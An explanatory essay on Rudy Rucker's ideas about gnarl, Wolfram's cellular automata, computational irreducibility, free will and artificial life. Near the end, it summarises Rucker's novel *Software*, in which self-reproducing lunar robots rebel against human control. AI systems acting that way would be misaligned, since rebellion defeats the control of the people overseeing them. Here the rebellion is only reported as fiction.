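# Rudy Rucker on computational irreducibility, gnarl and the unpredictability of AI

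## What does Rucker mean by "gnarly", and what did he take from Stephen Wolfram?

Rudy Rucker is an American mathematical logician, retired computer science professor and science fiction writer. He calls a process "gnarly" if it follows fixed rules but produces intricate, surprising results that no one can quickly predict. His examples include waterfalls, vines and human thought. He built the idea on the work of Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica. Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that very simple programs can produce much of the complexity in nature.

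After a doctorate in logic at Rutgers University (1973), Rucker taught mathematics and wrote popular science and fiction. In 1984 he interviewed Wolfram for an article. He recalls in Make's *Rudy Rucker talks to Stephen Wolfram* that the meeting converted him to the belief that everything in the world resembles a cellular automaton, a kind of parallel computation. (The date is a little uncertain, because Rucker (2005), in *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul*, puts his trip to meet Wolfram in April 1985.) He became a professor of computer science at San Jose State University in 1986. At a programmers' conference in 1987 he showed cellular automata running on a special circuit board. John Walker, a programmer at the graphics software company Autodesk, set out to do the same in software alone, and within a year Rucker was at Autodesk helping him write the program, CelLab. Rucker wrote *The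 Lifebox* partly to popularize Wolfram's ideas. It was published in 2005, with a second edition in 2016.

### Computation and cellular automata

In the book, Rucker defines a computation as "a process that obeys finitely describable rules". The process has to be deterministic, so that its present state and its rules fix what comes next, and the rules have to work as a recipe for producing the next state. "Act like yourself" does not qualify as a rule, because it requires a possibly endless account of how the thing behaves in every situation. The definition doesn't require a machine, an answer or a stopping point, so a pond or a society can be a computation. Rucker uses a separate, very simple test, which he calls a target detector, to decide when a computation is "done". For example, the test might check whether the ripples have sunk below some chosen height, or whether the votes are in and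 a new leader has taken office.

Rucker admits that the definition is imprecise, because "describable" has no exact meaning. He illustrates this with the Berry number, supposedly the smallest integer that nobody can describe in fewer than eighteen words. His phrase introducing it has seventeen words, so it contradicts itself if it counts as a description. He proceeds anyway, more like a physicist than a logician.

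Cellular automata shaped his thinking more than any other computations. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once by the same rule, with each cell's new value depending only on the old values nearby. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single row, every cell is black (1) or white (0), and a cell's new value depends on itself and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. His favourite is Rule 30, whose outputs are 00011110, or 30 in binary (MathWorld, *Rule 30*).

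| Old left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. The white cell just left of the black one has the neighbourhood 001, the black cell has 010, and the white cell just right of it has 100. The table gives 1 for all three, and every cell further out has 000 and stays white, so the second row is 111. The neighbourhoods in that row, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 11001 as the third row. The neighbourhoods there are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, so the fourth row is 1101111.

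```
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 1 0
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

After a few hundred rows, the left edge has settled into some regularity, while the rest looks random. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1 in the rows above) does not start repeating in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. He offered prize money for a proof that settles whether it ever repeats. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur website about the problem, still listed the question as open in autumn 2026.

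Rule 30 involves no chance, which Rucker emphasized in his 2003 review of *A New Kind of Science* for the Mathematical Association of America's *Monthly*. A system can look random because its surroundings keep disturbing it, or because it began in a random state. Neither applies to Rule 30, and Wolfram calls what it produces intrinsic randomness.

### Four classes and a surfers' word

Wolfram ran all 256 rules and sorted the results by eye. In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), he presented evidence that every one-dimensional cellular automaton falls into one of four classes. The table lists these classes alongside the examples and the simpler three-part division that Rucker uses.

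| Wolfram's class | Behaviour | Typical rule | Rucker's examples | Rucker's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Dies out or becomes uniform | 254 | A fire that burns down to ashes | Predictable |
| Two | Repeats, or nests copies of itself | 250, 90 | Sunrise and sunset, the seasons | Predictable |
| Three | Seethes without visible order | 30 | Radio hiss, snow on a TV screen | Random |
| Four | Local structures move about and interact, without repeating | 110 | Clouds, trees, the flow of thought | Gnarly |

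Besides looking at the pictures, Wolfram tested a rule by starting it on two random rows that differed in a single cell and tracking the difference. Rucker reports in the review that the difference vanishes in class one and stays where it is in class two. In class three it widens by one cell per update. In class four it spreads intermittently, usually by travelling on a glider, a small pattern that keeps its form as it moves across the grid.

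The same four kinds of behaviour appear in automata with more colours, wider neighbourhoods or more dimensions, and in Turing machines, the idealized computers of mathematical logic. Wolfram found them in every style of computation, and Rucker repeats the computer scientist Brian Silverman's comparison of this result with the logicians' discovery in the 1930s that every reasonable definition of "computable" picks out the same functions. The comparison is generous to Wolfram, because the equivalence of the logicians' definitions has been proved, while the four classes are a pattern observed in many experiments.

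Rucker also changes the order of the classes. Wolfram numbers them by increasing complexity, according to Wolfram Science's *Four Classes of Behavior*, whereas Rucker places class four between the repetition of class two and the apparent randomness of class three. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram credits Christopher Langton, Wentian Li and Norman Packard, among others, with studying this idea in the 1980s. With class four in the middle, classes one and two can be merged into "predictable", leaving three kinds. Rucker attributes the three kinds to Wolfram in his 2010 blog post *Wolfram's Teachings. Natural Language*, but Rucker condensed the scheme himself and named the middle kind "gnarly".

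Rucker (2012) explains in "Gnarly SF", an essay in *Collected Essays*, that a gnarl is a knot in the wood of a tree. Californian surfers used "gnarly" for complicated, fast-changing surf, and it came to describe anything with surprisingly intricate detail. He sets aside its other sense, "disgusting". His best illustration is water flowing in a channel. A slow flow is smooth, with a predictable pattern of ripples. With more water, the ripples begin to cross and waver, and eddies and whirlpools form, which is what Rucker calls gnarl. With a huge volume, the water seethes with no visible structure. Only the amount of water has changed, so gnarl here is a zone on a scale, and Rucker speaks of "low gnarl" near the predictable end and "high gnarl" near the random one.

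### Wolfram's larger claims

The relevance of this way of sorting computations to waterfalls depends on a much bolder proposal of Wolfram's, that every process, in nature or elsewhere, can be viewed as a computation. Rucker called this view "Automatism" in his review and "universal automatism" in the book. "I'm not sure if I subscribe to universal automatism or not," he writes near the start of the book, and he says one reason for writing it was to find out where the view leads. He admits to being deeply convinced that he is "something richer than any mere calculation". But he also thinks the view is less far-fetched than it sounds, since computations can generate very beautiful patterns, and he is prepared to follow the argument even if it turns out that he is a computation himself.

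Wolfram's second large claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence (PCE), is that almost all processes that are "not obviously simple" are "computations of equivalent sophistication". According to Wolfram Science, the website that carries the text of Wolfram's book, there is "essentially just one highest level" of sophistication, and nearly all processes that don't look simple reach it. Rucker's example is the leaves of a tree moving in the wind. Under the PCE, their motion is as sophisticated a computation as the one inside his head.

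Computations at the top level are called universal, which means they can imitate any other computation when given the right input. Matthew Cook and Wolfram proved that Rule 110 is universal, even though its whole definition is a table of eight entries like the one above. The PCE is a conjecture that generalizes from such cases. In 2003 Rucker tried to state it exactly. He took "obviously simple" to mean that some method always settles whether the computation will reach an end state, and "of equivalent sophistication" to mean universal. Read that way and without the "almost", the principle is false, because some computations are neither simple in this sense nor universal, as logicians have known since the 1950s. The remaining claim is that such in-between cases hardly ever arise naturally. Rucker thought this the most interesting part of the PCE, but he also found it "at least plausible" that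 natural counterexamples exist, with Rule 30 as a candidate. Two years later, in the book, he judged the PCE likely to be true of all the interesting processes in nature, while noting that nobody had settled whether Rule 30 is universal.

Wolfram derives computational irreducibility, the idea that matters most to Rucker, from the PCE. A process is irreducible if you can't learn its outcome with much less work than running it. The standard contrast is planetary motion, since Newton's laws let an astronomer calculate where a planet will be many years from now without stepping through the days between. Wolfram thinks such shortcuts are rare because a forecaster is also a computation. If the weather is already as sophisticated as anything can be, no forecaster has a more powerful kind of computation that could predict it faster than it unfolds. Rucker prefers the word "unpredictable", which he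 defines more exactly.

### Do the classes need a definition?

Critics object that Wolfram never formally defined his four classes, and that formal definitions can leave no general method for deciding which class a computation belongs to. Rucker replies that rough concepts are normal in a young science. He says that people with an open mind can tell the classes apart, and that a few borderline cases do not show that the classes are unreal.

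Wolfram gives a similar account. On Wolfram Science, he recalls that he first based the classes purely on the general look of the patterns, and that most of the detailed properties he measured later corresponded to the classes. He concedes that some rules fall into different classes under different definitions, but calls such rules "quite unusual". He also says there that in most cases the only way to discover a rule's class is to run it.

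The reply is convincing if people who know the classes sort familiar examples in the same way. But Rucker sorts the digits of pi, a very familiar example, in two ways. In "Gnarly SF", he lists the "startling yet computable digits of pi" as gnarly, together with a vine and a waterfall. In *The Lifebox*, he cites "the dull digits of pi" as a computation that is unpredictable but has no high-level pattern, which fairly describes class three. Wolfram's comparison also points to class three. He writes that pi's digits are a little like the centre column of Rule 30, in that a definite algorithm produces them but they then seem random for all practical purposes.

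A later passage in *The Lifebox* suggests a solution. The Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, is universal, so it can show any of the four behaviours given a suitable starting pattern. Rucker says it will look like class three if it imitates a random number generator, but he counts it as class four when it emits gliders in clusters that follow the digits of pi. The same digits could then be class three when printed and class four when carried by gliders. This is consistent, but it makes the class depend on how a computation is displayed as well as on the computation itself. The claim that nature's interesting patterns are gnarly then becomes partly a claim about what attracts human attention.

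In a postscript to a mid-1980s essay on cyberpunk fiction, Rucker places living things midway between a "crystal", such as a million letter A's in a row, and a "gas", such as a million random letters. Both are quick to print, although the program for the random letters has to contain all of them. An oak tree grows from a compact genetic program through decades of biochemical steps. Rucker had once come across a measure of this difference that does not rely on the eye, which the physicist Charles Bennett calls logical depth. It is the amount of computation needed to produce a thing from its shortest program. Pi is clearly not a gas on this measure, since a short program generates it. A short program also generates Rule 30's centre column, but the direct method takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth cell, or roughly a trillion for the millionth. Unless someone finds a much faster method,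 Rule 30 is deep and belongs with the oak tree rather than with radio hiss. Logical depth therefore measures the long computation behind a gnarly thing, but not the visible structure that is supposed to distinguish class four from class three.

This does less harm than it might, because the PCE and the claim about missing shortcuts apply to both class three and class four, which Rucker calls "complex". Which of the two classes pi belongs to therefore makes no difference to those claims. They do depend on distinguishing the complex classes from the simple ones, and judging that by eye can also lead to mistakes. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks quite random for 200 steps, but after step 251 it keeps a single value for at least a million more steps.

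## Why should a gnarly computation have no shortcut?

Rucker explained in his 2003 review why an irreducible computation can't be defined simply as one whose results nothing else reaches faster. A machine with more internal states can do several steps of any computation at once, so by that standard nothing is irreducible. The physicist Steven Weinberg had already made this point against Wolfram, remarking that it is why computer makers don't sell Turing machines. Wolfram had no formal definition with which to answer him.

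### How fast a shortcut has to be

In *The Lifebox*, Rucker tolerates modest speedups and rules out only enormous ones. He calls a computation predictable if some other computation reaches the same target states from the same inputs and is exponentially faster, meaning that

10^(fast time) < slow time.

A million is 10^6, so a shortcut for a million-step process would have to finish in fewer than six steps. A computation with no such shortcut is unpredictable, and one that can't be sped up at all is also strongly unpredictable.

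| Term | Greatest possible speedup | Rucker's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Exponential | Tripling a set of tally marks N times, which arithmetic replaces; the path of a frictionless body, which calculus replaces |
| Unpredictable | Less than exponential | Complex computer programs in daily use |
| Strongly unpredictable | None | Surf hitting a rock, a fluttering leaf |

Rucker allows for modest speedups because any program on a personal computer can have one, from a faster processor or a lookup table. Suppose a program is updating a row of 24 cells in a one-dimensional automaton. Updating one cell at a time takes 24 steps. But the new values of six neighbouring cells depend only on those six and one more at each end, so a table of 2^8 = 256 entries covers every case, and four look-ups can replace the 24 updates. The table speeds up every row, but never by more than a factor of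 six. Rucker reports that Wolfram agreed in conversation in 2003 that he too had exponential speedups in mind.

The book's appendix adds that classes one and two are predictable by definition, because a program that halts immediately leaves nothing to speed up. It also requires a shortcut to be exponentially faster in all but a finite number of cases, so a process can be unpredictable even if a shortcut works for most of its inputs.

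### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Rule 90 has a real shortcut. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and a single black cell grows into nested triangles. The pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black, and you can find which numbers are odd using an old theorem about binary digits. If the entries of row n are numbered from 0 to n, entry k is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a place where n also has a 1. Row 5 is 101 in binary, so its black entries are 0, 1, 4 and 5 (000, 001, 100 and 101 in binary).

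One million has twenty binary digits, seven of which are 1s, so row one million has 2^7 = 128 black cells. You can check any cell in that row in about twenty steps, while the direct method takes about a trillion updates. Read literally, Rucker's inequality requires fewer than twelve steps. Handling the digits in pairs reduces the number to ten, and he evidently means that the fast time should grow like the logarithm of the slow time.

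The method works because Rule 90 is additive. If you start with two black cells, you get the patterns each would produce alone, overlaid, with black cells cancelling where they coincide. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's old colour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. That "or" makes the rule non-additive, and nobody has found another property that would allow a similar method.

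Wolfram has offered three prizes of $10,000 each for answers to questions about Rule 30's centre column, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*. The first question is whether the column ever repeats, the second is whether black and white occur equally often in it on average, and the third is whether computing its nth cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n.

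Papers from September 2026 still leave all three unanswered, although there has been some related progress. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column of a single colour for any finite starting pattern, but not longer repeating cycles. In Rule 90, by contrast, the centre stays white for ever if you start with one black cell on each side of it. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that black and white are equally likely if the first row is random, but the proof doesn't cover a first row with a single black cell.

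*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) contains the result closest to Rucker's question. Any machine with a finite number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and then gives the colour of the nth centre cell would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out the simplest imitations of the Rule 90 shortcut, though a more elaborate one could still exist.

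If the answer to the third prize question is yes, the centre column is unpredictable in Rucker's sense, but a no would not settle whether it is predictable. For example, a method that found the millionth cell in a thousand steps would beat the proposed limit, but it would have to take fewer than twelve steps to meet Rucker's definition of prediction.

### Three separate conjectures

Rucker's Principle of Computational Unpredictability (PCU) generalizes from such cases: "Most naturally occurring complex computations are unpredictable." He distinguishes it from Wolfram's PCE and from his own Natural Unsolvability Hypothesis, which holds that most naturally occurring complex computations have an unsolvable halting problem for at least one choice of end state.

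One of his examples is a program that simulates a flock of birds. If the birds ever bunch tightly together at the centre of the screen, you will see it, but if they haven't after a hundred thousand updates, you still don't know whether they will. The halting problem for this simulation is solvable if and only if some program can identify every starting position from which the birds never bunch.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is unsolvable for every universal computation. If a program could detect every run that never ends, you could write a second program that takes any program's code and uses the detector to check whether that program would run forever on its own code. If it would, the second program returns zero. If the run instead ends with a number, the second program returns that number plus one. Given its own code, the second program would have to return a number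 different from the one it returns, so the detector can't exist.

Together with Turing's theorem, the PCE implies the Natural Unsolvability Hypothesis. The hypothesis does not imply the PCE, because some computations are neither simple nor universal. Rucker therefore prefers the hypothesis as the weaker claim, though he accepts that it could also be false.

The PCU is about whether you can predict a computation's result with far less work than running it. For example, you can always find out where the birds will be after a million updates by running the program, but there may be no much faster way. Rucker calls the PCU logically independent of the hypothesis about halting, which concerns questions such as whether the birds will ever bunch, and these may be unanswerable in general. (His summary of the point misprints "Unpredictability" as "Equivalence".)

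He shows that complex computations can be predictable by deliberately slowing one down. Any program can be changed so that it doubles a row of useless marks after every step. A run of n steps then takes about 2^n steps, so the original program is an exponential shortcut for the slowed one. (Multiplying the marks by ten instead satisfies the inequality with a ten in it.) This is why the PCU covers only "naturally occurring" computations. The trick also creates a difficulty for Wolfram, who derives irreducibility from the PCE. A universal computation slowed in this way is still universal, so universality alone does not rule out a shortcut.

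### Facts that no theory can prove

Rucker draws his Principle of Natural Undecidability from the Natural Unsolvability Hypothesis. He argues that for most naturally occurring complex processes, any correct formal theory of science will leave some statements about the process undecidable, meaning it can neither prove nor disprove them.

The argument begins with a process whose halting problem is unsolvable and a formal theory that proves nothing false. A program can list all the theory's proofs. Suppose that whenever the process would never reach the end state from some input, the theory could prove it. Then searching the list would detect every endless run, and the halting problem would be solvable. So for infinitely many of these inputs, the theory can't prove that the process never reaches the end state. It can't prove that the process does reach it either, because that is false.

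This step is a theorem, and so is Turing's. Rucker assumes the rest, namely that natural processes are computations and that most of the complex ones have unsolvable halting problems. He also has to idealize these processes, because he notes that everything dies, which would put every organism in class one. He therefore asks the reader to imagine living systems that could go on indefinitely. As a graduate student he dreamed of finding a physical counterpart to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and he thinks this principle is one.

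His list of potentially undecidable statements includes the claim that nobody will ever bounce a golf ball a thousand times in a row off a putter head. The argument does not show that this or any other statement on the list is undecidable. Even when a problem is unsolvable, many predictions can still succeed. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) points out in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the halting problem rules out a single method that works for every input, but still allows many methods that each handle a broad range of cases.

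### Does universality rule out shortcuts?

Scott Aaronson's *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002) questions Wolfram's case for irreducibility using complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. Wolfram had examined all the Turing machines with four states and two symbols and found one that takes exponential time to solve a certain problem, which no other machine of that size solves faster. He conjectured that no machine of any size is substantially faster. Aaronson doubted that the survey could be extended even to five states, since nobody then knew how long a five-state machine could run before halting.

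In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, answered that question by proving that the longest run that halts from a blank tape is 47,176,870 steps. So five-state machines were manageable, at least for that question. But Wolfram's conjecture covers machines of every size, so surveying small ones can't prove it.

Aaronson also pointed out that proving a system universal does not prove that it computes quickly. The proof that Rule 110 is universal had it simulate a Turing machine through a chain of intermediate systems, and the methods known in 2002 made the simulation exponentially slow. In that case the Turing machine would be an exponential shortcut for the automaton that simulates it, as in Rucker's spoiled program.

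Turlough Neary and Damien Woods closed this gap in 2006, when they proved that Rule 110 can imitate a Turing machine without exponential slowdown. Their proof gives Wolfram and Rucker a much better argument than universality alone. Complexity theorists have known since the 1960s that some problems require exponential time on any machine. Rule 110 can work through those problems without that slowdown, so no exponential shortcut can cover all its starting rows. Such a shortcut would solve those problems in less time than they require.

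The argument shows that some starting rows have no shortcut, which is enough to satisfy Rucker's definition. A forecaster would also want to know whether a particular row is one of them, and the argument doesn't establish that. Aaronson gives an example of how much this can matter. He considered the problem of deciding whether a final row of Rule 110 could have come, a set number of steps earlier, from a starting row with some chosen property. He suspected that versions of this problem are as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. But there are as many possible starting rows as final rows, so a final row has one ancestor on average. For nearly all final rows, a program can quickly trace the few candidates back and check them.

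There is no proof of this kind for surf and leaves, and Rucker says that the PCU "remains only a conjecture", supported by the fact that it seems to hold for the natural processes that Wolfram and others have looked at. He also cites historical evidence against it. Positional notation and calculus each brought exponential speedups that nobody could have imagined beforehand, and he allows that an idea "as radical as calculus" might do it again. He imagines beings who could scan the Earth and, within seconds, work out your dreams tonight and the swirls in your shower drain tomorrow. He thinks he has good arguments against this possibility, but says he may be wrong.

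### What this means for ordinary forecasts

The weather would still be unpredictable in Rucker's sense even if a computer could simulate it perfectly, a thousand times faster than it happens. The computer would simulate a whole day in about 86 seconds, which is fast enough for forecasters, but a thousandfold speedup is only linear. Rucker's inequality also isn't suited to single forecasts, because the time limit it sets depends on the unit. If the day is measured in seconds, the simulation has to finish in under five seconds, but if it is measured in milliseconds, the simulation has to finish in under eight milliseconds. The definition makes sense only as a comparison of how two running times grow.

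Real weather forecasts must therefore fail for other reasons, and Rucker gives the usual ones in discussing the fluttering leaf. Nobody can measure the leaf's shape and the air's speed exactly, and small errors grow so fast that a simulation would match the real leaf for a fraction of a second at most. He concludes that the leaf is strongly unpredictable, but chaos and imperfect measurement would spoil the forecast even if there were a shortcut.

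A standard example from chaos theory makes this clear. Choose a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. An exact formula gives the nth value directly:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

The process has a shortcut but is still hard to predict, because any error in the starting value doubles at each step on average. After fifty steps, a measurement accurate to fifteen decimal places is useless for predicting the value.

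Rucker nevertheless applies the PCU to everyday life. His examples of predictions we would like to make include which checkout line will move fastest and, for a fox, which way a rabbit will run. In most cases, he says, the faster emulation is a dream. But a fox needs only a roughly right answer a moment early, and foxes do catch rabbits. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally that scientists grade predictions by accuracy, confidence and range, and that even the best predictions are imperfect. Irreducibility rules out only predictions that are perfectly precise, cover every case or reach indefinitely far ahead.

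The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much becomes predictable when you give up the fine detail. They divided an automaton's row into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a simpler rule for updating the coarse cells. From every possible starting row, coarsening first and then running the simpler rule had to give the same result as running the original rule and then coarsening.

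They succeeded with 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 146 looks random, but if you group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128. Under that rule, every black stretch bordered by white shrinks steadily until it vanishes, so the pattern's future is easy to calculate. Even Rule 110, which is universal, can be coarse-grained into something predictable. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale.

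In a reply of sorts, Rucker's appendix argues that a "weak emulation", in which several states of the original correspond to one state of the model, is of limited use because chaos soon makes the model's results diverge from the original. This is a fair warning about weather models, but it doesn't apply to Israeli and Goldenfeld's work, because they accepted only coarse rules that stay exactly right forever.

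A better reply is that the coarse description may leave out everything of interest. The predictable version of Rule 110 tracks the block 01010, which the rule never produces. The block can appear only in the starting row, so this version predicts that it will be gone after the first coarse step. The Rule 146 example is more informative, but nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. The researchers could not coarse-grain sixteen rules, including Rule 30, and they didn't know whether this was because of the rules themselves or their limited computing power.

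## What follows for minds and for artificial life?

Rucker counts thinking among the naturally occurring complex computations that his PCU covers. He suspects that thinking is also strongly unpredictable, which would mean that nothing could work out your thoughts sooner than your brain does.

### Can a mind get ahead of itself?

The stronger claim rests on the brain being physical. You can speed up a program by running it on a faster chip, but Rucker points out that you can't do the same for a leaf fluttering in the wind. If the wind blows harder, the leaf moves differently instead of making the same movements faster. He expects growing organisms to behave the same way, because the chemicals that shape a fetus diffuse at fixed rates. A fetus grown at double speed might look "more like a stork or a cabbage leaf" than a baby. Coffee and stronger stimulants seem to speed up the brain, but he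 isn't sure that a stimulated brain just has the same thoughts sooner.

Learning is a harder case for Rucker because it does make people think faster. Most of the gain is modest and comes from grouping similar situations and keeping a stock response for each, much like the lookup table that speeds up a cellular automaton. But occasionally an insight clarifies a whole area of life. Rucker accepts that this can be an exponential speedup, which would seem to make the mind predictable by his own definition.

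Rucker gives two replies. First, a mind that gains an insight starts to think in a new way, so it is no longer the mind it was trying to predict. It can't foresee the results of the new way of thinking any better than it could those of the old: "It's like you can never manage to stand upon your own shoulders." Second, a mind works on many levels at once. You may suddenly understand why you keep having the same quarrel, but that doesn't let you work out your moods and passing fancies before they arrive.

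The definition has a separate problem because people die. If mental states can be recorded finitely, a large enough lookup table could list your state of mind at every moment of your life. Reading an entry takes hardly any work, so every mortal mind would count as predictable. Rucker admits this. He replies that filling in the table would take an enormous computation, that his definition "doesn't fully capture this subtlety", and that later writers may improve on it. Alternatively, he idealizes the mind as he does other living things, by imagining that it lives forever, perhaps as software. The first reply is more convincing, because you can't use the table to predict a life if you have to live that life to fill it in. The second makes the definition work only for immortal minds, which nobody has.

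### Free will

Rucker takes his account of free will from Wolfram. When someone hands you a menu, you have to consult your appetite, remember other meals and imagine the dishes to find out what you want. The menu and the state of your brain already determine what you will order, but Rucker says deciding feels free because you have no quicker way to learn the answer than to decide.

He illustrates it with his retirement from San Jose State. He was tired of preparing lectures and wrestling with ever-changing software, and he wanted more time to write. Then the university offered its faculty a small payment to leave, and he took it. Looking back, he thinks the decision was inevitable. But if you had asked him just after the offer arrived, he couldn't have said yes or no, because his computation "wasn't done".

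Some people object that this makes free will an illusion. Rucker asks whether they would prefer to choose at random. He notes that simple deterministic rules already produce results that look random, and he assumes that a deterministic computation also underlies quantum mechanics. Tossing a coin to make up your mind only gives the computation one more input. You also can't prove your freedom by doing the opposite of what you want, because whatever you do is what you wanted, and you don't control what you want.

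These are good replies to anyone who equates freedom with randomness, but they don't show that unpredictability is enough for freedom. Rucker considers the fluttering leaf strongly unpredictable, yet nobody thinks it has free will. He has explained why a determined choice can feel open to the person making it, but not how the choice could be free.

Rucker also makes the bolder claim that "neither I nor anyone else" can predict what he will conclude. His point about insight doesn't establish that other people can't, because it rests on the assumption that your own mind is the only hardware with enough information to attempt the forecast. You would have trouble forecasting your own thoughts on any hardware, because the forecast is itself a thought and alters the mind it is about. But an outside observer with an exact copy of your brain, and of whatever you were about to see and hear, could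 run the copy without disturbing you. Rucker doubts that anyone will ever make such a copy, but his objection is a practical one, that the brain's fine detail may be too delicate to capture.

The PCU doesn't rule out the observer either, because it allows a thousandfold speedup here, as it does for the weather. A copy running that fast would simulate your ten minutes with the menu in 0.6 seconds, so the observer could write down your order before you had read the starters. The observer would have to hide the forecast from you, since a contrary diner who read it could order something else, much like the second program in Turing's proof. To rule out this observer, Rucker needs thought to be strongly unpredictable. He bases that claim on the impossibility of measuring a physical system exactly, which still leaves room for rough or short-range forecasts.

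Observers can forecast many of a person's decisions without a copy of that person's brain. Rucker says his big decisions surprised other people, but a colleague who knew how he felt about teaching could reasonably have expected him to retire.

### The lifebox, the soul and the seashell

The title of *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* refers to the conflict between seeing the mind as a computation and feeling that you are something more. Rucker treats the three terms as a Hegelian thesis, antithesis and synthesis.

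Rucker uses "lifebox" to mean a database of a person's memories, with software that answers questions as that person would. In his sketch, an old man tells his life story to a small device, which asks follow-up questions and links the stories together. After he dies, his grandchildren can ask it about his first car. In the book's title, the lifebox is the thesis and stands for universal automatism as a whole, including consciousness. Rucker doesn't think the device itself would be a person. He imagined making one from his own books and journals, and judged that without far more powerful software it would be "just another work of art".

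The soul is the antithesis, the belief that no mechanical model captures what we are. Rucker tries to reconcile it with the thesis through the seashell. Some cone shells have intricate patterns that look like the output of a one-dimensional cellular automaton, and Rucker says that is what they are. The growing lip of the shell acts as a row of cells, in which some chemicals promote pigment and others suppress it. As the shell grows, each new strip records the next row. If the mind is gnarly in the same way, it could follow fixed rules and still have the endless variety that makes people feel they have souls.

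He also suggests what these patterns might be in a brain. He distinguishes wandering trains of thought from loops, such as an argument you keep replaying. His model for the trains is Brian's Brain, a two-dimensional automaton invented by Brian Silverman. Each cell is ready, firing or resting. A ready cell fires if exactly two of its eight neighbours are firing. A firing cell always rests on the next step, then becomes ready again. The diagram shows a small glider, with F for firing, R for resting and a dot for ready.

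```
Before      After
. R F .     . . R F
. R F .     . . R F
```

The two ready cells just ahead each touch both firing cells, so they fire. The cells just behind also touch both, but they are resting and can't fire, so the pattern moves forward. Silverman once left the program running on an early Apple computer for a year, and the activity never died out. Rucker uses scrolls for the loops. Scrolls are rotating spiral waves that wear away any new pattern you drop into them.

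The evidence for all this is introspection and a resemblance between pictures. Neurons also aren't connected only to their neighbours, since some have fibres up to a metre long. Rucker replies that if you stretched and tangled an automaton's connections, gliders would still move through it, although a brain scan wouldn't readily show them. This answers the objection but makes the proposal hard to test.

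Endless variety doesn't explain why a computation should feel like anything, so Rucker turns to the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who thinks consciousness arises when a brain represents itself reacting to things. A well-programmed creature in a computer game could meet a simple version of this standard. Rucker concedes that when he calls a ghost in Pac-Man conscious, he is "just playing a language game". He wants to show only that we have no reason in advance to deny that a program could have a mental life like ours.

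### Three rules for a flock

Artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in programs and machines, gives Rucker working examples of gnarl that are much simpler than a mind. His favourite is the simulated flock devised by the computer scientist Craig Reynolds, whose birds are called boids. Each boid follows three rules:

- Change speed to avoid bumping into the boid in front or being hit from behind.
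- Turn to fly parallel to your neighbours.
- Head towards the centre of the flock.

The turning rules often conflict. If a boid's neighbours are flying north while the centre of the flock lies to the east, the boid might fly north-east. Boids can give the rules different weights, and they turn gradually. No boid leads and no rule describes the flock as a whole, yet the boids form clusters that wheel, merge and split, while single boids cross from one cluster to another. These clusters remind Rucker of gliders, so he puts flocking in class four.

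Rucker contrasts boids with Braitenberg vehicles, simple simulated carts that steer by fixed lights. A cart with a single reflex usually ends up repeating its path, which is class two behavior. Boids react to one another, so everything a boid steers by is also moving.

This is again a judgement by eye, and programmers adjust their flocks until they like the look of them. "When we simulate a flock, we're hoping to see a class four computation," Rucker writes. But he also reports that most settings produce one, so careful tuning can't be the whole explanation.

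### Evolving what nobody can design

Nobody has a short list of rules for a mind. In *The New AI * Bot Writers * What is Reality?*, a June interview, Rucker (2026) recalls deciding that the software needed to bring a lifebox to life was too complicated for people to write and might have to evolve. Because of gnarl, designers also often can't tell from a robot's design how it will behave. Evolution doesn't require them to predict this, because a program tries out many variants, scores them, and replaces the worst with altered or combined copies of the best.

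In Rucker's novel *Software* (1982), robots on the Moon build factories that make more robots. They reproduce, compete and soon rebel against human control. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine can, in principle, build another like itself if it carries a description of itself, which it follows as instructions and also copies for its offspring. In a later novel, *The Hacker and the Ants*, programmers test a household robot in 256 simulated homes. They breed from the 64 best robots and also breed increasingly difficult homes, until one has a father who hunts the robot with an axe.

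Some such search is unavoidable, because nobody could check every possibility. A creature with only twelve settings, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^384 possible versions, or about 4 × 10^115. (Rucker's figure of 10^120 is too high, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

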